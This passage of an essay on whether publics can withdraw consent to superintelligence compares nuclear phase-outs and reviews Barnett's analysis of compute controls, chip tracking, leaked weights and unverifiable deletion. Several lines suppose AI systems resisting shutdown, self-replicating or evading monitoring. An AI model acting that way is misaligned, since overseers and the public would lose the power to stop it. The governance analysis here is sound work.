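Quasi-option value also differs from a right to withdraw because it exists only while there is something left to learn that could change the decision. If everyone were certain that superintelligence would turn out well, the power to withdraw permission would have no quasi-option value. Yet on Dougherty's account, Bethany could close her lawn even though her suspicion was mistaken. If publics have a similar right, they keep it even when there is nothing left to learn.

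People may knowingly agree to things that leave them worse off on average, as lottery players do, so a very low expected value would not prove that a public's approval was void. The models can measure how much value the public loses by giving up the power to withdraw. In the example, an approval that the public could reliably withdraw is worth 64 and an irrevocable one is worth 10. Voters would need some idea of that difference before their agreement to an irrevocable approval could count as informed.

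## Cases in which publics withdrew approval of a technology

The worked example's value for an approval that the public could withdraw depended on an assumed probability that the withdrawal would succeed. Past technologies offer some evidence about that probability. Nuclear power is the most useful case, because since the 1970s several countries have approved it, withdrawn their approval and in some cases reversed the withdrawal. Switching a reactor off stops it from producing electricity and new waste, but the spent fuel already there remains dangerously radioactive for many thousands of years.

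### A finished plant that never opened

Austria finished its first nuclear power station, at Zwentendorf, in 1978. The chancellor, Bruno Kreisky, wanted voters to approve the plant before it started operating, and he expected them to. On November 5, 1978, 50.5% of voters rejected it, a margin of about 30,000 votes out of 3.2 million. Parliament banned nuclear power the following month. Kreisky had hinted that he might resign if he lost, so some people may have voted against him rather than the plant. He stayed in office, and six months later his party won a larger majority.

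The owners kept the Zwentendorf plant ready until 1985 in case parliament lifted the ban. By then the plant had cost about 14 billion schillings, or roughly €1 billion. A coal-fired station at nearby Dürnrohr supplied some of the electricity Zwentendorf would have generated. In 1999 parliament wrote the ban into the constitution, and it was still in force in 2026.

Austria had never started the reactor, so it had no spent fuel to store and no customers who relied on the plant. When the public withdrew permission to operate it, the country was left mostly with a debt. A public that refused superintelligence after developers built it but before anyone used it might also lose little except the investment. Unlike an idle reactor, however, an idle model could still lead to harm, because a thief could copy its weights.

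### Closing plants that were already running

Italy had four nuclear plants when it voted on three nuclear questions in November 1987, a year and a half after the Chernobyl disaster. The questions concerned the government's power to choose sites over local objections, payments to towns that accepted plants, and the national utility's right to join nuclear projects abroad, but not whether to close the existing plants. Between 72% and 81% of voters chose to repeal each provision, and the government treated the result as a rejection of nuclear power altogether. The last two plants closed in 1990, according to World Nuclear News' *Italy's Senate approves a return to nuclear power* (2026).

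The closures left Italy with decades of dismantling. Sogin, the state company responsible for the work, has estimated the cost at more than €7 billion, which customers pay through their electricity bills. In December 2023 the government was still publishing lists of possible sites for a national waste repository. Italy also continued to use nuclear electricity, becoming one of Europe's largest consumers of power from nuclear plants in neighboring countries (Zampano, 2026, *40 years after Chernobyl, Italy greenlights a return to nuclear energy*). A country that switched off its own superintelligence could similarly end up buying services from someone else's.

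Germany withdrew approval of nuclear power through elections, protests and changes of government over more than twenty years, without ever holding a referendum on it. A coalition of Social Democrats and Greens agreed on a phase-out with the utilities in 2000 and passed it into law in 2002. The law gave each reactor a quota of electricity that it could still generate before closing. In 2010 Angela Merkel's conservative-led government extended the reactors' lives by an average of 12 years.

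That extension had been in force for about three months when the Fukushima accident began in Japan on March 11, 2011. Merkel ordered the oldest reactors offline within days. Parliament then permanently closed eight of the country's 17 reactors (Foro Nuclear, *Germany's Chancellor Merz says the nuclear phaseout was a "huge mistake"*) and set deadlines for the others. The final three shut down in April 2023, a few months late because Russia's invasion of Ukraine had caused an energy crisis. A democratic government can therefore stop a dangerous technology quickly, at least when it has enough other sources of electricity.

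The utilities sued. In December 2016 the Federal Constitutional Court upheld most of the 2011 law, but it required compensation for the part of the 2002 quotas that some companies could no longer use and for money that companies had invested in reliance on the 2010 extension. It required no compensation for the extra operating years granted in 2010. In 2021 the government agreed to pay four utilities about €2.4 billion, including €1.4 billion for the Swedish company Vattenfall, which dropped an international arbitration claim.

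This is a useful precedent for the compromise of compensating developers. The companies had no right to keep the permission they had been given, but they could recover some of what they had spent because of it. The compensation came to about €29 per resident, which Germany could easily afford. Compensation for superintelligence could be far larger, since AI companies invest hundreds of billions of dollars a year. Germany also paid more because companies had invested in reliance on the brief extension before the government reversed it.

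Germany's nuclear phase-out also left the waste behind. In 2017 the utilities transferred about €24 billion to a public fund, and the state took over responsibility for storage. Germany still has no permanent repository. Politicians chose the village of Gorleben in the 1970s, but the site became a symbol of the anti-nuclear movement and the repository never went ahead, as DW's *Germany won't return to nuclear power, chancellor says* (2026) recounts.

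Replacing the electricity also did harm. Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022), in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, found that coal plants and imports replaced most of the output lost in the closures after Fukushima. They estimated the cost to society at €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mainly from deaths caused by air pollution. German renewable output has since grown by more than nuclear output fell, as defenders of the phase-out point out, but that growth could have replaced coal if the reactors had kept running. Shutting down a dangerous technology can therefore be a mistake even when the shutdown goes as voters intended, because people may die from whatever replaces the technology.

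### Votes that governments did not carry out

Sweden held an advisory referendum in March 1980, a year after the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. It had six reactors in operation and six more finished or under construction. Voters had three options, and all of them ended in a phase-out:

- Line 1 would use all 12 reactors and then phase them out at a pace the economy could bear. It won 18.9%.
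- Line 2 would do the same, with more public ownership. It won 39.1%.
- Line 3 would stop the expansion and close the six operating reactors within ten years. It won 38.7%.

After Sweden's referendum on how to phase out nuclear power, parliament set 2010 as the final date. Six more reactors started up after the vote, doubling the number in operation. Parliament abandoned the 2010 deadline in 1997. Only two reactors closed because of the phase-out, in 1999 and 2005, and the state compensated their owner. Another four closed between 2015 and 2020, mainly because they were losing money.

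Officials could defend the expansion of nuclear power because 58% of Swedish voters had chosen an option that allowed it. Opponents could reply that nobody had voted to keep nuclear power indefinitely, because that option was not on the ballot. A public that voted to end superintelligence "when the economy allows" would probably have the same dispute, and the date would be easy to postpone while the system was useful.

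Taiwan closed its nuclear plants even though voters tried to stop the phase-out. Governments of the Kuomintang, now the main opposition party, built the island's three working plants in the 1970s and 1980s (Global Taiwan Institute, *From “Nuclear-Free Homeland” to Pragmatic Pivot*, 2026). Taiwan was under martial law until 1987, so the public had little say in the original approval. The Democratic Progressive Party won the 2016 election promising a nuclear-free Taiwan by 2025 and put the deadline into law.

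In November 2018, Taiwanese voters voted to abolish that legal deadline. Two months later, the economics minister nevertheless announced that no plants would restart or get extensions, citing practical conditions and public opposition. The reactors continued to close as their 40-year licenses expired. In May 2025, days before the last reactor's license ran out, the legislature passed an amendment allowing reactors to operate for 60 years, but it came too late to keep that reactor running. *Taiwan votes in favour of return to nuclear energy* (World Nuclear News, 2026) describes this sequence.

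Taiwan's experience supports Jefferson's argument that expiry is different from repeal. The operating licenses of its nuclear plants had end dates, so the government could close the plants by letting the licenses expire, even after losing a referendum and a vote in the legislature. An end date on a license for superintelligence could likewise let a government shut down a system that the public wanted to keep.

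The closures left Taiwan with spent fuel at the plants and about 100,000 barrels of low-level radioactive waste on Orchid Island, home of the Indigenous Tao people. A fourth plant, at Lungmen, had cost more than NT$280 billion when the government halted work on it in 2014, and voters refused to start it in 2021. Taiwan has also come to rely more on imported gas. The state utility's gas costs were more than NT$70 billion above prewar levels by the end of August 2026, according to *Taiwan industry seeks nuclear restart and utility relief amid energy costs boom* (Liu, 2026). World fuel prices caused that increase, but reactors would have reduced Taiwan's exposure to it.

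### Reversing a refusal

In August 2025, three months after its last reactor closed, Taiwan voted on whether to restart the plant, Maanshan. About 74% of votes were in favor, but the proposal failed because they fell short of the required quarter of the electorate. On November 28, 2026, voters considered a broader proposal to end the nuclear-free policy. World Nuclear News reports preliminary counts of 7,434,677 in favor and 4,557,768 against, or about 62% to 38%. This proposal passed with a smaller majority because turnout was roughly twice as high. A threshold like this prevents a small minority from changing policy when turnout is low, but it also counts people who don't vote as supporters of the status quo. If the same rule applied to withdrawing approval of superintelligence, low turnout could keep the system running even if most of those who voted wanted to shut it down.

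The 2026 vote does not itself repeal any law or restart a reactor. The cabinet said it respected the result and would continue to expand renewable energy. But the utility had already submitted a restart plan in March, and the regulator finished reviewing it in September (World Nuclear News, *Taiwan regulator completes review of restart plan*, 2026). The Korean-language article *TSMC Can't Run Without Nuclear Power* (Do, 2026) gives 2028 as the planned restart date, three years after the closure. The plant could restart that quickly because it is still standing.

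Germany has gone further in dismantling its plants. In March 2026 Chancellor Friedrich Merz said he regretted the phase-out but that "the decision is irreversible", as quoted in Energy Connects' *EU Made 'Mistake' in Phasing Out Nuclear, Von Der Leyen Says*. In June a group of former plant managers wrote to him that restarting the recently closed plants was technically feasible. They relied on a report prepared with the pro-nuclear group Nuklearia, which found that up to 14 reactors could return if dismantling stopped and preparations began in January 2027. The managers conceded that the operators had no interest in restarting the plants under current rules, according to World Nuclear News' *Former managers call for restart of German nuclear power plants* (2026).

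There are also political obstacles. Changing the law would require the votes of the far-right AfD, and Merz has said he will not work with that party. His Social Democrat coalition partners still oppose nuclear power. Even if a future parliament removed those obstacles, it could not undo the dismantling. Each year of demolition destroys some quasi-option value, just as building on wild land does.

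Italy took much longer to reconsider. In June 2011, three months after Fukushima, 94% of voters rejected plans for new reactors, on a turnout of about 55%. In 2026 parliament passed a law preparing for a return to nuclear power, by 155 votes to 86 in the lower house and 81 to 51 in the Senate. Pagella Politica's *Che cosa prevede la nuova legge sul nucleare approvata al Senato* (2026) explains that the law gives the government 12 months to write rules on licensing, safety and waste. It does not authorize any reactors, and Italy still has to create a nuclear safety authority and train people. The companies involved hope to have a first reactor by 2035, 45 years after the last plant closed. Voters had rejected nuclear power in two referendums, but parliament passed the law without holding a third.

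Sweden kept six reactors, but adding new ones is still slow. AFP's *Sweden to start building new nuclear reactor by 2026* (2024) reported that Prime Minister Ulf Kristersson promised in September 2024 to start building a new reactor before the 2026 election. By June 2026, the project company had chosen a supplier, and the state had decided to buy 60% of the company for up to 1.8 billion kronor ($190 million). Parliament also authorized up to 34.3 billion kronor in further capital. The first unit should start in the mid-2030s, according to World Nuclear News' *Swedish state taking majority stake in Videberg Kraft* (2026).

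In November 2026 the Centre Party, which had campaigned for Line 3 in 1980, joined a coalition that promised to continue the nuclear expansion (Cunnane, 2026, *New Swedish government to maintain nuclear focus*). Four days later a government inquiry proposed that the state compensate owners if political decisions force reactors to close (Regeringskansliet, 2026, *Utredning föreslår statlig ersättning om kärnkraftsreaktorer avvecklas på grund av politiska beslut*). Guaranteed compensation would make investors less afraid of another reversal, but it would also make a reversal more expensive for later voters.

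These histories weaken the claim that refusing a technology is always easy to reverse. A legislature can lift a ban in a day, but rebuilding an industry may take decades. For superintelligence, the delay would probably be shorter if engineers kept working on ordinary AI during the ban, and longer if the ban dispersed researchers and destroyed their equipment.

### Whether people can forget how to build something

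Closing a reactor leaves people with the knowledge of how to build another. South Africa tried to remove its nuclear weapons capability more thoroughly. Its government had secretly built six bombs in the 1970s and 1980s. President F. W. de Klerk decided to give them up after taking office in 1989, and workers dismantled them, melted down the uranium cores and destroyed the design documents. South Africa joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991. De Klerk revealed the program to parliament in March 1993, and international inspectors confirmed that it had ended.

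South Africa's dismantling of its nuclear bombs shows that a state can give up a powerful technology it already has, and that outsiders can check that it has done so. But the country kept the highly enriched uranium, and its engineers still knew how to build the bombs. The case also isn't evidence about democratic consent, because most South Africans had no vote and almost nobody knew about the program, so the public never approved the bombs or withdrew approval.

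Those memories might matter less with time. Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, sociologists of technology, argued in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995) that weapons design depends partly on tacit knowledge, meaning skill that people learn through practice and cannot fully write down. If designers stopped working and trained no successors, that skill would be lost when they died. The weapons would then be partly uninvented, because anyone who wanted them would have to redo much of the work of inventing them.

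MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed nuclear weapons designers, who described years of apprenticeship before a newcomer's judgment could be trusted. They also looked at how long other countries took to build their first atomic bomb. The Soviet Union had detailed information about the American design from the spy Klaus Fuchs, and Britain had scientists who had worked on the wartime project. Both still took about as long as the Americans had, or longer. If written information were enough, copying should have been much faster.

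An American experiment in the 1960s provides evidence to the contrary. The Livermore weapons laboratory asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from public information, and within about three years they had a credible design. However, they didn't have to build it, and manufacturing requires additional skills. In the 2000s the United States struggled to resume making Fogbank, a secret material used in some of its warheads, because it had demolished the old factory and most of the experienced staff had left. Engineers eventually found that the original process had relied on an impurity whose importance nobody had recognized.

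MacKenzie and Spinardi accepted that nuclear weapons could be reinvented after uninvention, and that this would be easier than inventing them the first time, because people would know that the weapons were possible and would have better computers. But reinvention would still take time, during which governments might notice a new program and stop it.

Very little of this protection applies to a model that already exists, because other people can use the weights without having the skill of the engineers who produced them. A thief would still need suitable chips and some competence in running large models, but wouldn't have to repeat the training. A copy of the weights is more like a finished bomb than a blueprint, and it is easier to keep because a bomb's materials decay and need replacement.

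Tacit skill matters more for making new models than for running existing ones. Training a leading system takes practical experience of handling failures, choosing data and keeping thousands of chips working together, and making the chips takes far more. If a ban lasted long enough for experts to retire without successors, restarting development could be slow. But a surviving superintelligence might know or rediscover these skills, and could teach them to anyone with access to it. The sociologists' argument therefore gives some support to withdrawing permission for development, but hardly any to withdrawing permission to operate existing systems, unless officials could also find and delete the copies.

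### When stopping does harm

A closed nuclear reactor is usually safer than a running one, but suddenly stopping some technologies could be more dangerous than continuing to use them. Researchers have studied this problem for solar geoengineering, which nobody has yet used on a scale that would noticeably change the climate. Under the usual proposal, aircraft would release sulfur compounds high in the atmosphere, where they would form tiny particles that reflect a little sunlight. The particles would fall out within a year or two, so aircraft would have to keep replacing them.

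Reflective particles released by aircraft would hide the warming from greenhouse gases without removing the gases. If the flights stopped, most of the hidden warming could arrive within a decade or two, which researchers call termination shock. Matthews and Caldeira (2007), in *Transient Climate–Carbon Simulations of Planetary Geoengineering*, found that temperatures could then rise up to 20 times as fast as they were rising at the time of the study. Farmers and wildlife would have far less time to adapt than without the intervention. A public that had approved geoengineering could lawfully withdraw its approval and still be afraid to stop the flights.

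Parker and Irvine (2018), in *The Risk of Termination Shock From Solar Geoengineering*, replied that earlier work had focused on how bad a sudden stop would be and neglected how likely it was. The particles already in the air would give governments some months to resume flights after an attack or accident, and a country with spare aircraft could take over. A government that wanted to end the program could do so gradually. If the particles were offsetting 1°C of warming, phasing them out over 50 years would add about 0.2°C per decade, roughly the rate at which the planet was already warming early this century. Even a sudden stop would do little harm if the particles were offsetting only a small amount of warming.

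This reply is convincing about accidents but less reassuring about consent. Parker and Irvine expect the system to be most resilient if a few powerful countries agree to run it and keep backup equipment. That arrangement would also make the system harder for anyone else to stop. If voters in one country withdrew permission, another country could send its own aircraft. Most of the adults who voted for a 50-year phase-out would also die before it ended, and every government during that time would have to continue it.

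A society that ran its hospitals and power grids on superintelligence could face its own termination shock if it shut the system down. Backup capacity would help the public withdraw consent if it consisted of people and simpler software that could do the essential work. Extra copies of the superintelligence would protect the service from accidents but make an order to stop harder to enforce. If operators phased the system out, each stage would need a fixed date and an outside check. The public would do better to limit its dependence at the start, since a system that does little can be stopped without much preparation.

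### How far reactors resemble superintelligence

A decision to abandon nuclear power is unusually easy to enforce. Germany had 17 reactors to close in 2011, all at known sites, and inspectors could see whether they were running. A decision to abandon a superintelligence would be harder to enforce because someone could copy the model's weights and restart it abroad, which is impossible with a reactor.

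Substitutes also existed, though some were dirty or expensive. Before Fukushima, Germany got about a quarter of its electricity from nuclear power and could replace it with coal, gas, renewables and imports. France got about 70% from nuclear power. A 2015 French law set a target of 50% by 2025, but the government later postponed it to 2035, and parliament dropped it in 2023. Heavy dependence was not the only reason, but France's experience suggests we should not expect a society to give up a system that does most of its important work. A superintelligence that did things no human could do might have no substitute.

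The choice of countries also makes withdrawal look easier than it was. Austria, Italy and Germany are well known because they closed or abandoned their plants, while most countries that built reactors never tried to get rid of them. These five cases cannot be used to estimate a probability for the formal models, but they show that withdrawal is possible under good conditions, though even then it can take decades.

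Above all, voters and their governments kept their power throughout. Nuclear companies could lobby, advertise and threaten higher prices, but they could not overrule a parliament, and their reactors had no aims of their own. When Germany ordered its plants to close, the utilities sued but switched the reactors off while they waited for a ruling. A company that controlled a superintelligence might be able to defy such an order instead of challenging it in court, and a system with its own aims might not let the company switch it off.

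## Technical analyses of recalling models, chips and know-how

To enforce a withdrawal of permission for superintelligence, officials would need to know where the chips are, what they are computing and who has copies of the weights. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) asks whether governments will still be able to restrain AI if they later decide to. He thinks they can keep this ability if they act soon, but that several developments already under way could remove it, in some cases permanently.

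Barnett writes about governments rather than voters, but a government that cannot restrain AI cannot carry out its voters' decision to stop it. The same developments could therefore leave the public with a right of revocation that exists only in law. Keeping the power to restrain AI would not be enough, since a government could still ignore its voters.

### The controls a withdrawal would need

Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and is a coauthor of the draft treaty in which Scher and colleagues propose a worldwide halt. *The Closing Window* assumes a system of controls taken from that draft:

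- Governments ban any training run that uses more than a set amount of compute, called the threshold.
- They move all clusters of AI chips above a certain size into monitored data centers, where equipment checks that nobody is using the chips for banned training.
- They follow new chips from the factory, so that only monitored data centers receive them.
- They restrict research that would make the threshold useless, such as research into training equally strong models with less compute.
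- They let other governments verify all of this, since few countries would hold back for long if they suspected a rival of racing ahead.

People could keep using existing AI systems. Barnett argues that governments would need largely the same controls to slow AI development, or steer it toward safer methods, as to stop it. A public that wanted to withdraw only part of its consent would therefore still need most of those controls. Governments that rely on lawsuits or companies' own safety reports could manage with fewer controls, but they would be less sure that anyone was complying.

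The controls are meant to prevent anyone from training a "catastrophically dangerous" model, which Barnett defines as one that could cause catastrophic harm directly, substantially help someone develop such a model, or be modified to do either. A superintelligence would almost certainly qualify, but much weaker models might too. Control could therefore start to weaken before superintelligence existed, and perhaps before anyone had asked the public to authorize it. Barnett assumes that the AI systems of mid-2026 did not yet qualify, which is disputable because the leading companies were already racing to automate their own research.

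### Fifteen ways to lose the option

Barnett lists 15 developments that would make restraint harder and rates how easily governments could reverse each one.

| Development | Effect on a government trying to stop AI | How hard to reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Existing chips disappear from view | Smuggled, stockpiled or military chips stay outside the monitored data centers | Difficult |
| Chip production spreads | Officials have many more factories to watch | Difficult |
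| Operators defeat the monitoring | Known data centers do banned work undetected | Reversible |
| Distributed training improves | Developers combine many small clusters into one large training run | Difficult |
| Algorithms keep improving | Small clusters become able to train dangerous models | Almost impossible |
| New kinds of AI appear, or models gain ability by running for longer | Training compute no longer indicates danger | Almost impossible |
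| Research limits fail | Researchers keep improving methods in secret or abroad | Difficult |
| Someone trains a dangerous model | Officials have to control use as well as training | Almost impossible |
| The weights leak or the developer releases them | Anyone with suitable chips can run the model | Almost impossible |
| Models that can run without people get loose | Copies spread by themselves | Almost impossible |
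| Society comes to depend on AI | Voters resist restraint | Difficult |
| AI companies gain influence | Lobbying blocks restraint | Reversible |
| Countries refuse inspection | Rivals cannot trust one another to hold back | Reversible |
| Threats of enforcement are not credible | Countries break the rules and expect no penalty | Reversible |
| Geopolitics changes | More countries have to agree, or war prevents any agreement | Difficult |

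The ratings are Barnett's judgments, and he gives no probabilities or timescales for them. All five of the "almost impossible" ratings concern information, either methods people have learned or models they have already trained. Chips and political arrangements are at worst "difficult" to recover. Distrust between rivals, for instance, need not be permanent, since the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites under the START treaties despite their hostility.

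Even a reversible failure can have lasting effects, because one failure can cause another. In Barnett's chart of these connections, eight other developments can lead directly to someone training a dangerous model. He rates two of the eight, defeated monitoring and refused inspections, as reversible. A government might persuade a rival to admit inspectors after five years of refusal, but any model the rival had trained in the meantime would still exist.

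### Stopping further training

Permission for further development is the easiest to withdraw. Barnett estimates that training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), each chip draws about 1,000 watts, as much as a microwave oven. The chips alone would therefore use 10 to 100 megawatts. A site that size is hard to hide from satellites, electricity companies and anyone with access to shipping records. Officials could order the operator to stop the training run, or cut the power if they distrusted the operator.

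They would have more trouble with a data center that was allowed to stay open, because the same chips can train new models or run old ones. Inspectors would have to tell the two activities apart, ideally without seeing everything a company was doing. The tools for this are still only prototypes and demonstrations, and Barnett thinks they would have to withstand attacks by states. If governments didn't trust the tools, they could demand to see all the work on the chips. As a last resort, they could switch the chips off and let inspectors from rival countries confirm it. Switching them off would also end the services people were still allowed to use, so voters who chose a limited withdrawal could lose far more than they had expected.

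Regulators have already lost track of some chips. *Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that by the end of 2025, smugglers had brought computing power equal to 660,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips into China, in breach of US export controls. That was about 3% of the world's total, and several times what a leading training run needs. The figure combines two estimates, one based on chips diverted from lawful channels and the other on sales by dealers inside China. Indictments and press reports accounted for almost 300,000 of the H100-equivalents. The rest is an allowance for undetected smuggling, so the 90% range is wide, from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Many of the sales reporters traced involved a few hundred or a few thousand chips, too few to train a leading model.

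Distributed training could make small groups of chips more useful. The chips in a training run usually sit close together because they constantly exchange results. Newer methods let each cluster work longer between exchanges, so clusters in different places can train one model over the internet. Barnett cites a group that trained a model with 72 billion parameters across participants who did not need to trust one another. That model is much smaller than the leading ones, but small groups and large companies continue to publish improvements to these methods.

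Governments could respond by limiting how much memory an unmonitored cluster may have, or by monitoring smaller clusters. Internet providers could look for the traffic patterns that distributed training produces, though a skilled operator might disguise them. Each measure would require officials to watch more people who had done nothing wrong.

### Stopping a model that already exists

Permission to operate a finished model is much harder to withdraw. Barnett points out that a model trained on 100,000 chips can run on a cluster of only a few. The weights of the largest models that anyone may download take up about a terabyte, so they would fit on a portable drive. Thirteen H100 chips, with 80 gigabytes of memory each, could hold a terabyte of weights and use about as much electricity as 13 microwave ovens. Newer chips hold more. The weights of a superintelligence might be larger, but they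 would have to be hundreds of times larger before a single copy needed a site as conspicuous as developers' training sites.

A developer also makes many copies of a model during training. It runs instances on different chips and repeatedly saves intermediate versions, called checkpoints. Even if the developer obeyed a public order to delete everything, officials who watched engineers wipe every drive on a list could not be sure that the list was complete. Tamper-proof records would help, but someone might still have extracted the weights through a side channel, by working them out from physical traces such as a chip's power use. Barnett notes that this would be much easier for the developer than for an outsider, and he calls verifiable deletion "an unsolved problem".

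An honest developer would therefore be unable to prove it was honest. Other governments would share the public's doubt, and a government that suspected its rival of keeping a copy would have a reason to keep one too.

Cryptographers have made more progress on a related problem, machine unlearning, which means altering a trained model so that it no longer reflects particular data, perhaps because the person who supplied the data has withdrawn consent. *ZK-APEX* (2025) describes a way to prove, without revealing the model's weights, that its answers come from the altered version. The method guarantees what the paper calls "verifiable use" but does not cover physical deletion of the old weights. A hospital using a similar method might be able to prove to the public that it was running an approved model, but it could not prove that the banned model had been deleted.

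Barnett thinks that once someone has trained a dangerous model, officials should at least monitor what its developer runs and watch for attempts to smuggle out the weights. That might be too late if someone had already copied them. If the developer had shared the weights with a small group, officials might stop them from spreading further but would struggle to confirm that they had succeeded. If thousands of people had downloaded the weights, officials would have to find every cluster capable of running the model, including very small ones. A capable system might also resist being stopped.

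A government could end most of the system's influence on work, medicine and politics without finding every copy. A service with millions of users needs large data centers, which the government could close or restrict to approved models. A copy on a dozen hidden chips might survive, but it could not run a country's hospitals. Ending most of the system's influence may be what many voters wanted when they withdrew their permission.

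Closing the large data centers would remove most of the danger from millions of copies working at once, but little of the danger from a single hidden copy that could design a biological weapon. Barnett worries most about models that can do AI research, because they could find better methods without large training runs. But a copy with very few chips might make slow progress, since many research ideas need large experiments to test. Small clusters are also becoming more useful. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves, had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while its computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold. The same amount of hardware could run nearly twice as many agents as a year earlier.

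### Recalling methods

Even if officials found and deleted every copy of a model, someone could train another. Doing so would take less compute each year, because researchers keep finding more efficient algorithms and better training data. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 every year. A monitored data center could therefore train a dangerous model without exceeding a fixed limit on training compute, so governments would have to keep lowering the limit. Eventually a cluster too small for anyone to monitor would be enough. If a single consumer graphics card could do the job, Barnett thinks controls based on compute would probably become infeasible.

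Researchers disagree about how quickly the compute needed for a given level of performance is falling. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites a study of 231 language models in which it halved every 8.4 months, a little under a threefold gain each year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of 2 to 6 times a year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) examines how quickly later developers matched earlier models using less compute. For each level of ability, it fits a line through the most efficient models to measure how steeply the compute requirement fell. The weighted average of these rates was 60 times a year, but the median was only 16.

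At the low end, Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* finds a gain of about 1.6 times a year with data and model size held constant. That excludes improvements in data, which may account for much of the total. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of 10 times a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50.

The table shows how long it would take, at a steady rate, for the number of chips a model needs to fall from 100,000 to 100, with the same type of chip used for the same length of time.

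| Yearly gain in efficiency | Where the figure comes from | Years until 100 chips are enough |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 times | Gundlach, with data and model size fixed | 14.7 |
| 3 times | Low end of Barnett's range | 6.3 |
| 10 times | Epoch AI's best guess | 3.0 |
| 60 times | High end of Barnett's range | 1.7 |

At any of these rates, a ban that limited only the size of training runs would become ineffective within a generation, and at the higher rates before many legislatures had finished their terms. The controls therefore also limit research.

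These rates might overstate how fast people could rebuild a banned model. Developers often train a new model on the output of a stronger existing one, a technique called distillation. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the training compute. If a government had fully removed the stronger model, nobody could use it as a teacher. But some of the studies tried to exclude distilled models and still found rapid gains, so distillation is unlikely to explain all of the progress.

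Algorithmic progress seems to have improved efficiency more in larger training runs. Small runs may therefore miss most of the gains, but a hidden cluster could be large enough to benefit. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that for a run of 10^16 operations, a decade of progress may have improved efficiency only about 20-fold, less than better hardware did. An H100 can perform roughly 10^15 operations a second, so one chip could finish a run of that size in about ten seconds. A cluster of 100 H100s working for three months could exceed 10^23 operations, and at that scale the paper's estimate of the total gain is more than 20,000-fold. As Epoch AI points out, this estimate extends a trend far beyond the experiments behind it.

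Slowing this progress would mean restricting what people study. Barnett suggests that governments could track leading AI researchers and regularly interview them about their work. Relatively few people can advance the most capable systems, so other countries might notice if many of them vanished into a secret program. But researchers could move to a country that refused to cooperate, and governments are unlikely to open classified laboratories to inspectors. Monitoring researchers would also achieve much less if AI systems could do the research themselves.

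A public that withdrew its consent could limit research to prevent new methods from appearing, but it could not remove the ones already published. Tacit skill may fade with disuse, but a published algorithm stays in thousands of archives, and a competent engineer can use it decades later.

### What chips still allow governments to do

Methods and weights are of little use without hardware, which is unusually easy to control at its source. Epoch AI reports that one company, TSMC, makes nearly all of the most advanced AI chips, mostly in Taiwan. Three companies make most of the memory these chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that etch the finest features onto silicon. Barnett thinks tracking new chips would be considerably easier than finding those that companies have already sold. New manufacturing processes have taken decades to mature, so a rival source would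 probably not appear suddenly. But China has made some progress toward one. Huawei, which US export controls have cut off from TSMC, still supplied about 6% of AI chips in 2025 through a separate chain of manufacturers.

If governments controlled the supply of new chips, the hidden ones would gradually wear out, but estimates of how long this would take differ. Princeton CITP's *Lifespan of AI Chips* gives a useful life of one to three years, and SpaceDaily reports a Meta study that found an annual failure rate of 9%. Goedecke cites evidence of longer lives from Google, which has described eight-year-old chips in constant use, and from the head of Amazon's cloud business, who said in February 2026 that the business had never retired a server of the A100 generation, introduced in 2020.

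The shortest of these estimates are partly based on when a chip stops being worth its electricity compared with a newer one. That would hardly matter to someone who was hiding a banned model and couldn't buy newer chips. At a failure rate of 9% a year, about half of a hidden stock would still work after seven years, and almost two fifths after ten. If research continued and efficiency tripled every year, each surviving chip would also become far more useful for rebuilding a model. Wear would therefore help a government only if it had also slowed research and could keep the controls in place for a decade or more.

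### Preparing before anyone wants to withdraw

Barnett recommends that governments take five measures now, none of which would stop AI development:

- Find out where existing AI chips are, and act against smuggling.
- Keep chip production concentrated in a few places, by controlling exports of the machines that make chips.
- Pay for or require better tools for monitoring what chips do.
- Keep track of what AI systems can do, through compulsory reports from developers, protection for whistleblowers and possibly resident inspectors of the kind that nuclear plants have.
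- Begin diplomacy, especially between the United States and China, by exchanging information about large data centers and the abilities of unreleased systems.

Governments have partly begun the first of these. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the US Commerce Department restricted sales of AI chips to third-party data centers in countries under arms embargoes and required licenses for five more countries. Congress was also considering a Chip Security Act, which would require a way to check the location of exported chips.

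The strictest version of chip tracking would have each chip answer signals from servers at known locations. A signal cannot travel faster than light, so a quick reply proves that the chip is nearby. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that a congressman said Nvidia's representatives had told him the company could do this, although the industry's trade group had called such tracking "potentially infeasible". *Tracking AI Chips* (2026), from the Georgetown University research center CSET, concludes that such checks would produce useful leads at a feasible cost but have significant shortcomings that have received too little attention.

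The bill would do less for a public that wanted to stop its own developers. The requirement, as quoted in Rehman's (2026) *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, covers chips that companies export or transfer abroad, but most AI chips are in American data centers. Those sites are easier to find, but knowing where a chip is doesn't reveal what it is doing. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, also objects that the bill allows periodic inspections instead of electronic checks and doesn't require them to be unannounced. An operator who knew when inspectors were coming could move chips or data beforehand.

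Barnett also suggests limiting direct chip sales to small buyers and encouraging them to rent computing power from large cloud companies, so that chips stay in a few places. That would give officials fewer sites to inspect, but it would also make a handful of companies more powerful, and he lists the growing influence of AI companies as a threat to restraint. A government that took this advice would need some assurance that the cloud companies would obey an order to stop.

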